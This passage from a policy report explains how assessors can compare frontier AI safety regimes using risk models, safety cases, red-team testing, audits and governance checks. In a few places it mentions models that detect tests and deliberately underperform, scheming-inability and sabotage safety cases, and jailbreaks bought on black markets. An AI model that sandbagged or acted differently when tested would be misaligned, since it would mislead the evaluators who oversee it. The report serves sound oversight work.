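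*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues for estimating risk in numbers. If a developer predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers know that something in the model is wrong, which they couldn't tell if the prediction were only that risk would rise "significantly". Numbers also let people see which step they disagree about and weigh trade-offs. For instance, if B's layers fail together, improving the filter from 80% to 90% would cut the expected damage from $150 million to $75 million, provided the checks still stopped a quarter of those who got past it. Raising the share that the checks stop from 25% to 50% would cut it only to $100 million.

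Critics answer that the inputs are mostly guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the data justify detailed models. Extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy". Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. AI models used as estimators may share the biases of the AI under assessment, because they are the same kind of system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that limits are hardest to set for rare, severe events, because reliable estimates are lacking.

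The argument that real-world outcomes will reveal a bad model is much stronger for cybercrime than for pandemics. On Righetti's figures, a decade without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be about 98.5% likely at the lower risk and 90% likely at the higher one, so it would hardly help anyone choose between them.

An assessor who avoids numbers still has to guess. Someone who reads both companies' policies and decides that B is safer because it has two layers is making an unstated assumption about how those layers fail. A compromise is to sort risks into broad bands, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls a semi-quantitative method. This suits a developer deciding which risks to tackle first, but it is too coarse for most tests of equivalence. If each band covers a factor of ten, regimes with expected damage of $110 million and $900 million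 can fall into the same band.

The critics have a stronger case against letting companies choose their own inputs. A developer that has to stay below a limit could adjust its guesses until it does, and outsiders would struggle to prove any single guess unreasonable. An independent assessor should therefore set the inputs that both regimes share and ask each developer for evidence about its own safeguards.

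### Reaching a verdict with poor inputs

Even without good estimates, an assessor can sometimes work out the best and worst cases. B's filter misses 20% of attempts, and its checks, on their own, miss 25%. No matter how the layers interact, B can't let through more than 20% of attempts, because every successful attempt has to get past the filter. With the other inputs unchanged, its expected damage is at most $200 million. B would pass without further testing if the margin were $150 million, but with a margin of $25 million, the assessor needs more information.

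Such a limit covers only the routes to harm that are in the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI risk models amount to lower bounds because they leave out so many scenarios. A high total can therefore be good evidence that a regime is unsafe, but a low one is poor evidence of safety. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion a year, a rough benchmark taken from California's definition of a catastrophe. Their estimate for open access through the developer's service exceeds this benchmark on every baseline in their table. Replacing the disputed 60% success rate with 8.4% would lower the central estimate only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, which is still far above the benchmark. Even on the lowest baseline, the other inputs would together have to be almost 14 times too high for the true figure to fall below $1 billion.

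The estimate for vetted customers is below $1 billion on every baseline, but only if vetting works as well as Anterola and colleagues assume. On their central figures, a developer's safeguards would have to cut harm to about 1.5% of its level under open access. They regard that figure as a target for auditors, who would need to measure, for example, how often impostors pass vetting.

Uncertainty about shared inputs affects a comparison of two regimes less than it affects the estimate for each one. Suppose the damage from a successful attack could be anything from $1 million to $25 million. Expected damage is then $10 million to $250 million under A, and $30 million to $750 million under B if its layers fail together. Because the damage per attack is the same for both regimes, B's expected damage is three times A's whatever the figure is, even though the ranges overlap. In a Monte Carlo simulation,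 the assessor should therefore use the same draw of each shared input for both regimes and look at the difference between the results, which comparing two separate ranges would hide.

Even a reliable ranking may not settle whether the regimes are equivalent. If each attack causes $1 million in losses, B's total losses exceed A's by $20 million and B passes the equivalence test, but at $25 million per attack the gap grows to $500 million and B fails.

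The assessor can then calculate how good B's checks need to be. To pass, the checks must stop at least 62.5% of the people who beat the filter if each attack does $5 million in damage, or 72.5% if it does $25 million. Suppose a red team as skilled as real attackers beats the filter 200 times, and the checks then stop 160 of those attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 85%, so B passes at every damage figure in the range. If the checks stopped only 130, the interval would be about 58% to 72%, and B would not have shown that it protects as well as A even at $5 million.

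## Comparing safety cases

A risk model estimates expected harm, but someone still has to justify the estimate. A developer can do this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers now write them for military aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

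### From a claim down to the evidence

A safety case has a top-level claim that is either true or false, such as "this model can't help an amateur make a nerve agent". The developer breaks this claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keeps dividing them until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence or sub-claims to the claim above them.

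Developers sometimes leave the argument out of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A low score on a hacking test may be good evidence, but someone still has to explain why a model with that score couldn't devise a new kind of attack.

A safety case also has to include its context, such as who will use the system, with what tools and for how long. A model might be safe enough for forty vetted laboratories to use but not for the public.

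Reviewers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. It may concern the claim (an amateur has already made a nerve agent with the model's help), the evidence (the testers used last month's version of the model) or the argument (the test covered chemical theory, but amateurs usually fail at the practical work). A good safety case lists the defeaters its writers considered and answers them.

Safety cases suit the comparison of regimes that have little in common. The assessor fixes the claim and lets each developer choose how to prove it, so a lack of classifiers doesn't automatically count as a gap, as it would in a crosswalk. A developer without them has to show why its model is safe enough.

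### One claim, argued from inability and from safeguards

Suppose developers A and B must each prove that, for the next three months, releasing its model to the public will add no more than 40 expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices. A argues that its model isn't capable enough to help novices much. B's model is capable enough, so B argues that its safeguards prevent novices from getting that help.

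*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case for an imaginary developer, and B's is modelled on it. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an attempt only if it takes the novice more than two weeks.

| What the developer must show about | A: the model lacks the ability | B: the safeguards block the ability |
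|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Experts have identified the tasks for which novices need help | The harmful requests used in testing represent those tasks |
| Effort in testing | Testers got at least as much out of the model as a novice could | The red team is more competent than the average novice, and well paid to succeed |
| The model's honesty | It didn't hide its abilities | It wasn't more careful than usual because it recognised a test |
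| The link to deaths | A model with these scores saves a novice little time | Evading the safeguards takes so long that most novices would give up |
| The next three months | Nobody will add the missing ability | The safeguards will stay in place, and B will fix new weaknesses in time |

A's evidence comes mainly from capability tests and perhaps a laboratory trial. B's red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many it obtains over time. B doesn't ban the team's accounts during this test, because constant bans would interrupt the search and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which it calculates by having a separate team try to open new accounts.

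Clymer and colleagues then convert time into harm with an "uplift model", which combines the time an attack takes with the time novices are willing to spend. In the invented and much simplified version below, each novice who persists long enough has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths.

| | Weeks of work needed | Novices a year who persist | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
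|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 100 | 5 | 50 | |
| A's model | 90 | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| B's model without safeguards | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| B's model with safeguards | 60 | 8 | 80 | 30 |

Both developers are below the limit of 40 added deaths, but the assessor should check that they have proved the same claim. The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong. A rival's model might already have cut the work to 70 weeks, at which 7 novices would persist. If B included that model in its baseline and A didn't, B would report 10 added deaths instead of 30 and appear to match A.

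The risk level also has to be a fixed amount. British safety regulation often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Two developers could both prove that they meet this standard and still leave very different risks, if reducing risk cost one of them more.

### What could overturn each case

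A jailbreak would barely weaken A's case, because it would unlock nothing very dangerous. Stealing the weights wouldn't help a novice much either, unless the thief could train the missing ability into the model. A's case would fail if someone showed that the testers had underestimated the model's abilities, for instance through a trial in which novices did far better with the model than without it, or a new way of prompting it that raised its scores.

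B's case still holds if someone finds a jailbreak and B fixes it quickly, but it fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief could remove every safeguard. It would also fail if novices were better at evading safeguards than the red team, perhaps because someone was selling a jailbreak that worked on every question. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team search social media and black markets, as a criminal would. Their hypothetical developer also buys any jailbreak that becomes cheap enough for a novice to buy.

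B's case depends heavily on how fast B reacts. If novices caused harm at the unguarded rate whenever the safeguards failed, a month of failure would raise that year's added deaths from 30 to about 107. The total would stay below 40 only if the safeguards failed for no more than about four days a year. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for corrections, which they call an arbitrary stand-in, but they also require the developer to show that the risk would stay below the limit if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. B would have to correct failures in much less than a month or start with stronger safeguards.

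If both developers' safety cases are wrong, B will probably find out first, because it logs suspicious requests and keeps attacking its own safeguards. A has concluded that its model can't do much harm, so it may have nobody looking for misuse and no safeguards to fall back on.

Some problems would undermine both safety cases. The same biologists might have advised both developers and overlooked an easier way to obtain a pathogen. Both models might also detect when they are being tested, in which case A's model could deliberately perform below its ability and B's could refuse more often than it does in real use. An assessor who treats the two cases as independent will be too confident that at least one developer is right.

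The cases also expire in different ways. A's case holds until the model gains the ability it lacked, which can happen without retraining if someone connects it to better tools. A then needs a new argument, because repeating the tests would only confirm that the old one no longer works. Anthropic expects arguments that an AI system won't commit sabotage to change in this way. These arguments may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but will later need evidence about monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's tendency to deceive.

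With biological weapons, leading developers had reached that point by May 2025. Clymer and colleagues noted that OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of its High threshold and that Anthropic had just activated stronger safeguards. An assessor who compares a leading developer with one further behind may therefore receive a safeguards case from the first and an inability case from the second.

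B can reuse its argument for a more capable model, but only if its safeguards improve too. Suppose B's next model cuts the time a novice needs without safeguards from 20 weeks to 5. If evading the safeguards still adds 40 weeks, a novice will need 45 weeks instead of 60, and more novices will persist.

### Why two sound cases may not show equivalence

Proving that two regimes are both below a limit establishes equivalence only if the limit is no larger than the equivalence margin. With a limit of 40 added deaths a year, the regimes could still differ by up to 40. If A's model adds 10 deaths a year and B's adds 30, both safety cases are sound. But if A is the reference and the margin is 10, B may add no more than 20, so it fails the equivalence test.

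An assessor can't judge whether two developers' models are equally safe by comparing the figures in their safety cases, because safety cases are meant to err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues ask for conservative estimates at almost every step. Suppose developer A estimates very cautiously and shows that its model adds at most 35 deaths, while developer B estimates less cautiously and shows that its model adds at most 32. B would look slightly safer even if its model actually added three times as many deaths as A's. The assessor therefore needs each developer's best estimate and the range around it, as well as the upper limit.

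B could instead make the comparison its top claim and try to prove that its model adds at most 10 more deaths than A's. Lee and colleagues include comparative arguments among their types and note that AI developers often argue that a system is "no worse than baseline". This case is harder to write, because B would need evidence that A's model adds at least 20 deaths. A's safety case won't help, since it shows only how high A's risk could be. B couldn't find such evidence in this example, because A's model actually adds 10 deaths.

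### Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's training cases

Anthropic used to define future levels of protection as lists of required controls. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" for more capable models and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead. For the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A and B could each try to show that. But Anthropic warns that developers may judge risk assessments very differently, so one company could find an argument strong when another would reject it.

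Anthropic presents its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and some internal ones, and explains which threats Anthropic assessed, what its tests found, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic has promised either to keep to the practices a report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. These promises matter for a comparison because an assessor may read a report several months after publication.

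In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and explain why. It does not have to conclude that risk is below a limit. A developer could admit that its model would add 200 deaths a year and still argue that medical advances made this worthwhile. If two companies concluded that the benefits justified the risks, an assessor would learn little about which one left more risk.

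In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that outside reviewers disagreed with some details of the company's safety case but agreed that it had shown the risk to be very low. Their agreement is encouraging, but one reviewer could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another could take it to mean one in a million.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. In November, in its account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI said it had introduced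 safety cases and that a model must pass one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for evidence about training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should start a prepared plan to pause all the affected training. An AI safety case needs a procedure like this more than a bridge's does, because its evidence can suddenly go out of date.

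Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's training cases would be awkward to compare because they cover different questions. The Risk Reports assess Anthropic's models against several threats, including biological weapons. The training cases concern whether a particular training run should continue, and deal mainly with misalignment. To compare protection against biological weapons, an assessor would have to ask both companies to argue for the same claim, covering the same uses and period.

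Customers have a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its software. The manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that it could include in its own, but according to the paper, frontier developers don't currently provide one. Lee and colleagues add that the model's supplier may update it without notice, so the manufacturer could end up relying on a safety case for a model it no longer uses.

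### Persuasive cases that are wrong

Writing a safety case means starting with the conclusion that the system is safe and looking for ways to support it, which encourages confirmation bias. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. They therefore failed to recognise the danger of fuel reaching hot pipes. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone already believes.

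Some AI researchers think the format itself is a mistake. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses an objection from AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. The paper replies that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But it agrees that many AI safety cases don't do this, because they are written after development to justify a release. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to explain the decisions that made its design safe, and couldn't rely on its test flights not having crashed.

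When an assessor compares safety cases, a company with skilled writers could make a weak regime look better than a strong one whose staff spent their time fixing its flaws. It helps if the assessor also asks for the raw test results, since good writing can't change how often the red team succeeded.

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that evidence is weaker now that AI makes polished arguments easier to produce. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without any person understanding them. They propose that whoever approves a system should complete a "Personal Understanding Statement", showing that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the person doesn't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues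 devised tests for these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

### Can an assessor put a number on confidence?

The definition of equivalence requires a stated level of confidence, so it would be convenient to calculate one from the safety case. In the outline published by Clymer and colleagues, eleven sub-claims have no further sub-claims beneath them. If an assessor is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is

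0.95^11 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. If the doubts may be related, the chance could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. To be 95% sure of all eleven with independent doubts, the assessor would have to be about 99.5% sure of each, which is a lot to ask of a statement such as "the red team is more competent than the average novice". The 57% also isn't the probability that the model is safe, because the top claim can be true even if one of the reasons for it is false.

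Researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), by Graydon and Holloway of NASA, examines twelve of them. The researchers who proposed these formulas had usually supported them with an example in which the answer looked sensible. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that every formula could produce an implausible result. They also found little evidence that any would give trustworthy answers in practice, and recommended against relying on them to approve critical systems without further validation.

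Averaging confidence across sub-claims has the same flaw as averaging framework scores, because the average can be high even when one component is zero. If ten sub-claims were certainly true and one was certainly false, the average confidence would be 91%, even if the false one was that B's safeguards would stay in place.

Bloomfield and Rushby answered this criticism in their work on Assurance 2.0, a method that Barrett and colleagues also use for writing and checking safety cases. They require reviewers to establish first that the argument is logically valid and that every known defeater has been answered. Reviewers use probabilities only after this step, to weigh the evidence and remaining doubts. This prevents a high average from hiding a fatal flaw, but the probabilities are still mostly expert judgement.

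*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. The paper found numerical confidence hard to justify but argued that the attempt improved the safety case, because estimating a probability forces people to say what they are unsure about.

Graydon and Holloway's criticism still applies to a single overall score, so an assessor shouldn't declare two regimes equivalent because their cases both score 90%. Numbers are more useful for the parts of a case that have data, such as the red team's success rate. For the rest, the assessor can ask whether the verdict would change if a sub-claim were false. If B would fail unless the red team was better than most novices, the assessor should get stronger evidence about the red team before deciding.

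### How reviewers look for flaws

Reviewers can counter confirmation bias by trying to prove a safety case wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this approach to a 2025 case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. The reviewers found that the top claim was too vague and that it was unclear which decision the case was meant to support. The case didn't adequately describe the AI system or the people and oversight around it, and it gave too little evidence about the organisation that produced it. Because some defeaters were unanswered, the reviewers couldn't assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved.

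The reviewers judged the case as if Google DeepMind were using it to approve a release, which is a higher standard than research normally has to meet. Their criticisms don't show that the models could scheme, but they do show why an assessor should be wary of counting defeaters. Critics can find much more to challenge in a detailed case than in a page of assurances, so reviewers should spend the same amount of time on each case and treat missing detail as a defeater.

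Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 explains, another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A dissent report is better than asking the people who wrote the case to criticise it themselves, but the dissenter still works for the company and may be reluctant to hold up colleagues. Two rival companies could exchange cases for the same purpose. They would have good reason to find faults but also some reason to exaggerate them, so the assessor would have to check their findings.

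Independent reviewers can still reach different verdicts if they disagree about what counts as good evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that a "robustness claim" may mean different things to different teams. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. For A and B, a common standard could require tests on the version the public will use, a minimum number of hours for testers and red teams, and the same experts to judge how much any help from the model would benefit a novice. The standard should let the developers choose their own safeguards so that it doesn't become another list of controls.

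The standard also has to cover simplifications. Every safety case contains some, and Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to look for them and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, Clymer and colleagues' model treats novices as working alone. If allowing for small groups would add 5 deaths to B's total, B would still be below its limit of 40. But 5 deaths is half of an equivalence margin of 10, so a simplification that is acceptable when approving B's model may be too crude for comparing it with A's.

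## Checking that safeguards and oversight work as described

In the last section's example, developer B's safety case held only if its safeguards failed for no more than about four days a year. B can have an excellent plan for fixing jailbreaks within a day and still take three weeks because its team is understaffed or busy with a product launch. The expected harm to the public depends on what the staff and their systems do, so an assessor has to compare how the regimes work in practice.

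Outsiders can also check one part of a company accurately and be wrong about the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well protected but miss a version with weaker guardrails built for one customer. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. It might also protect its public service well but its model weights badly. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

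### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a developer promises that within 24 hours its staff will review every conversation its classifier flags and block the account if necessary. An assessor could check that promise with five kinds of access. The results here are invented.

| Access | What the assessor finds | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | The framework contains the promise | The developer has said something that others can hold it to |
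| Confidential records | Staff reviewed 270 of 300 randomly chosen alerts in time | They meet the deadline about 90% of the time, if the logs are accurate |
| Staff interviews | Reviewers admit that they barely read some weekend alerts | Some of the reviews in the logs gave little protection |
| Model access | The classifier flags 700 of 1,000 harmful test requests | The promise doesn't cover about 30% of such requests |
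| Live testing | Testers make 200 harmful attempts on the public service without warning the reviewers, who block 113 of the accounts within 24 hours | The developer stops about 57% of such attempts in time |

Someone who read only the framework might have expected the developer to stop nearly all of them. If a rival promised a review within 48 hours but in practice blocked 80% of the accounts within 24 hours, a reader comparing the two documents would rank the companies in the wrong order.

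Records are most useful when the assessor chooses the sample. If all 300 randomly chosen alerts had met the deadline, the true share of late reviews would probably be below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. If the company had picked the 300, the result would show only that at least 300 alerts had met the deadline. Even a random sample leaves out anything that nobody recorded.

Interviews can help the assessor understand the records and decide where to look for problems, but they are a poor way to estimate how often problems occur. The assessor should talk to junior staff without their managers present and ask several people the same questions separately.

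An assessor with access to a model can turn individual safeguards on and off to see what each contributes. The assessor also has to check that the company has supplied the version the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing statistical "signatures" of the two versions' outputs.

Live testing measures the classifier, the reviewers and account blocking together, as a real attacker would meet them. Testers should use harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, and someone senior has to know about the test and keep it secret. The result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

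Testing also takes many attempts. With 113 successes in 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 63%. If two developers each stopped 57% of attempts, an assessor would need about 300 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of showing that the candidate was no more than 10 percentage points worse. A margin of five points would require about 1,200 on each.

An assessor doesn't have to obtain these kinds of access in order. Red teams often test a model without seeing the company's records, so they can measure how well its classifier works but can't find out who can overrule a decision to delay the model's release. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. These evaluators concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies make decisions.

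The same paper combines access, time and methods into four levels of assurance:

- **Limited assurance** takes a few weeks or months. The auditor tests one system and sees a small number of internal documents.
- **Moderate assurance** takes months at least. The auditor also reads records of decisions, interviews staff across the company and repeats some of its internal tests.
- **High assurance** takes years, and the auditor may examine anything that causes concern.
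- **Very high assurance** requires continuous checks that could catch a company actively trying to deceive the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the limited level. In January 2026 they expected moderate assurance to become practical by about the middle of the year, and thought the two highest levels still needed research. Auditors at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. This weakness is serious when a comparison could force a company to delay a model, because the company then has a reason to mislead the auditor.

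The assessor should examine both regimes in equal depth. If one auditor spends two weeks on developer A and finds 2 of its 20 faults, while another spends six months on developer B and finds 12 of its 15, B will look much worse although it has fewer faults. A company that compares itself with a rival faces an extreme version of this problem, because it knows only its own regime from the inside.

### Comparing how companies oversee themselves

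Somebody has to be able to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's policy, approve each Risk Report and any deployment plans that depend on it. They normally inform the board and the company's oversight trust afterwards. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the decision, so in both companies the people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run the business.

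An assessor could check whether anyone uses the power to stop a release by asking both companies for a list of releases they have delayed, changed or cancelled for safety reasons. An empty list might mean that staff never proposed an unsafe release, or that nobody dared to object to one. The assessor could tell these apart by looking for objections in the records and asking the people who made them what happened next.

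How freely people object depends partly on who can promote or dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one senior person who can receive these reports doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff can take complaints about that officer to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports. An assessor could read those updates, check what the company did about each complaint and find out whether the people who complained still work there.

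The assessor also needs a list of everywhere the company's models run, including training, internal research and customised versions, and of who or what monitors each one. The overall percentage of activity monitored can mislead. Suppose 95% of each developer's activity is public use and the rest is internal. If developer A monitors 99% of its public use and none of its internal use, it monitors about 94% of the total. Developer B monitors 90% of both, so it appears slightly worse, even though A doesn't monitor the internal use of its most capable models. METR had deep access for its October 2026 review and found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the company then acted on.

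Comparing how quickly companies fix problems is easy to get wrong, because the typical response may matter less than the slowest ones. Suppose A fixes 95% of serious weaknesses in 2 hours but takes three weeks over the rest, and B always takes 12 hours. A's median is six times better, but its average is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 504 ≈ 27 hours

If every weakness causes harm at the same rate until someone fixes it, A's weaknesses cause more than twice as much harm as B's. The time taken to fix a weakness should be counted from when it first becomes exploitable. If it is counted from when staff notice the weakness, a company that takes a month to notice looks as fast as one that notices immediately.

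Whether a company kept its past commitments is some evidence of whether it will keep its current ones. The assessor can go through old versions of the company's policy, list every promise that has a date or another clear test, and record whether the company kept it, kept it late, broke it or withdrew it before it fell due. Withdrawn promises need their own count, because a company could otherwise get a perfect record by withdrawing the difficult ones. The number of promises also matters, because a company that keeps 9 out of 10 has a better rate than one that keeps 32 out of 40 but may have done far less.

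Anthropic makes part of this work easier because it has to report any departures from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports and any Frontier Safety Roadmap goals it missed. The Roadmap is a public list of planned improvements. But Anthropic grades itself on those goals, so an assessor would want to see the evidence for the grades.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic has separate arrangements for reviewing its arguments and its procedures. Outside experts review the arguments in a Risk Report. This review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report has reached that point. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic says it wants to make comprehensive public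 reviews normal practice but is treating them as an experiment for now.

Anthropic gives the reviewers a version of the report, removing only what it must for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the report's reasoning, any claims they dispute and how the company could reduce the risk. They can't reveal confidential information, but they must say whether any of the redactions are material to their disagreements. This requirement is sensible because the public then learns when the missing passages matter.

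The policy doesn't guarantee reviewers access to models, logs or staff interviews, although Anthropic expects to answer their questions. Reviewers can therefore spot a weak argument more easily than a false statement. They also receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and the chief executive has normally approved it by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

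About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and shared the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, as promised. Anthropic could pass even if its classifiers had stopped working, so an assessor who took a pass as evidence of strong safeguards would be making an abstraction error.

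### What governments require

The outside evaluators who test models under the EU's code of practice can learn a lot about a model but less about the company behind it. The AI Office can learn some of what they miss by demanding documents. It could also ask two developers the same questions, which no company can do to a rival, though its small staff limits how often it can investigate that closely.

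Illinois law requires independent third-party audits, so a developer can't drop them as it could a voluntary promise. Morrison Foerster explains that the state's equivalence clause covers these audits. So far, though, the nearest federal counterpart is a voluntary accord.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of protection:

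1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have now agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they plan to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

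The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The accord allows for possible laws or regulations later. If the federal government turned it into law, Illinois officials might have to decide whether the accord's audits were substantially equivalent to their own. They would need to know how thorough the federal audits were in practice, which they couldn't learn from the accord's text.

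The accord doesn't specify who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of "vastly different levels of rigor". Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. One company could meet the deadline by having a firm that helped design its controls examine only a few of them, while another could meet it by giving auditors with no ties to the company access to everything.

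The auditors' standard is also a problem. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. If one company designs a filter to stop 95% of harmful requests and another aims for 60%, both can pass. The minimum standards due in January might help, but only if the companies adopt the same ones. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

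### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A description of how a classifier works could help a rival copy it or a criminal evade it, and each person given access to the weights is someone else a spy could bribe. An auditor who works for several developers would be an especially attractive target.

Auditors rarely need to take confidential material off a company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive even for them, though they would then have to trust the summary. The full report could go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version could be published.

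Anthropic's policy allows it to give different sections of a Risk Report to different experts, mainly to match their expertise. Dividing sensitive material this way also reduces the damage if one of them leaks it. But if one expert reads only about the filter and another only about account checks, both may miss that the same trick defeats both safeguards, so at least one person should see the whole argument.

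### When companies choose and pay their auditors

A company that pays its auditor can also replace it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Very few companies develop frontier AI, so an auditor that upset one of the accord's six signatories might lose a large part of its income.

Companies may also be able to shop around. Suppose a developer with an inadequate regime can approach five auditors in turn, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one will do so is

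1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The developer could then publish only the favourable report. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached would make this harder, and having a regulator assign the auditor would prevent it.

Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the trust has to approve its choice of reviewer. Anthropic also says that reviewers shouldn't depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A firm that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers might still qualify, and it would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

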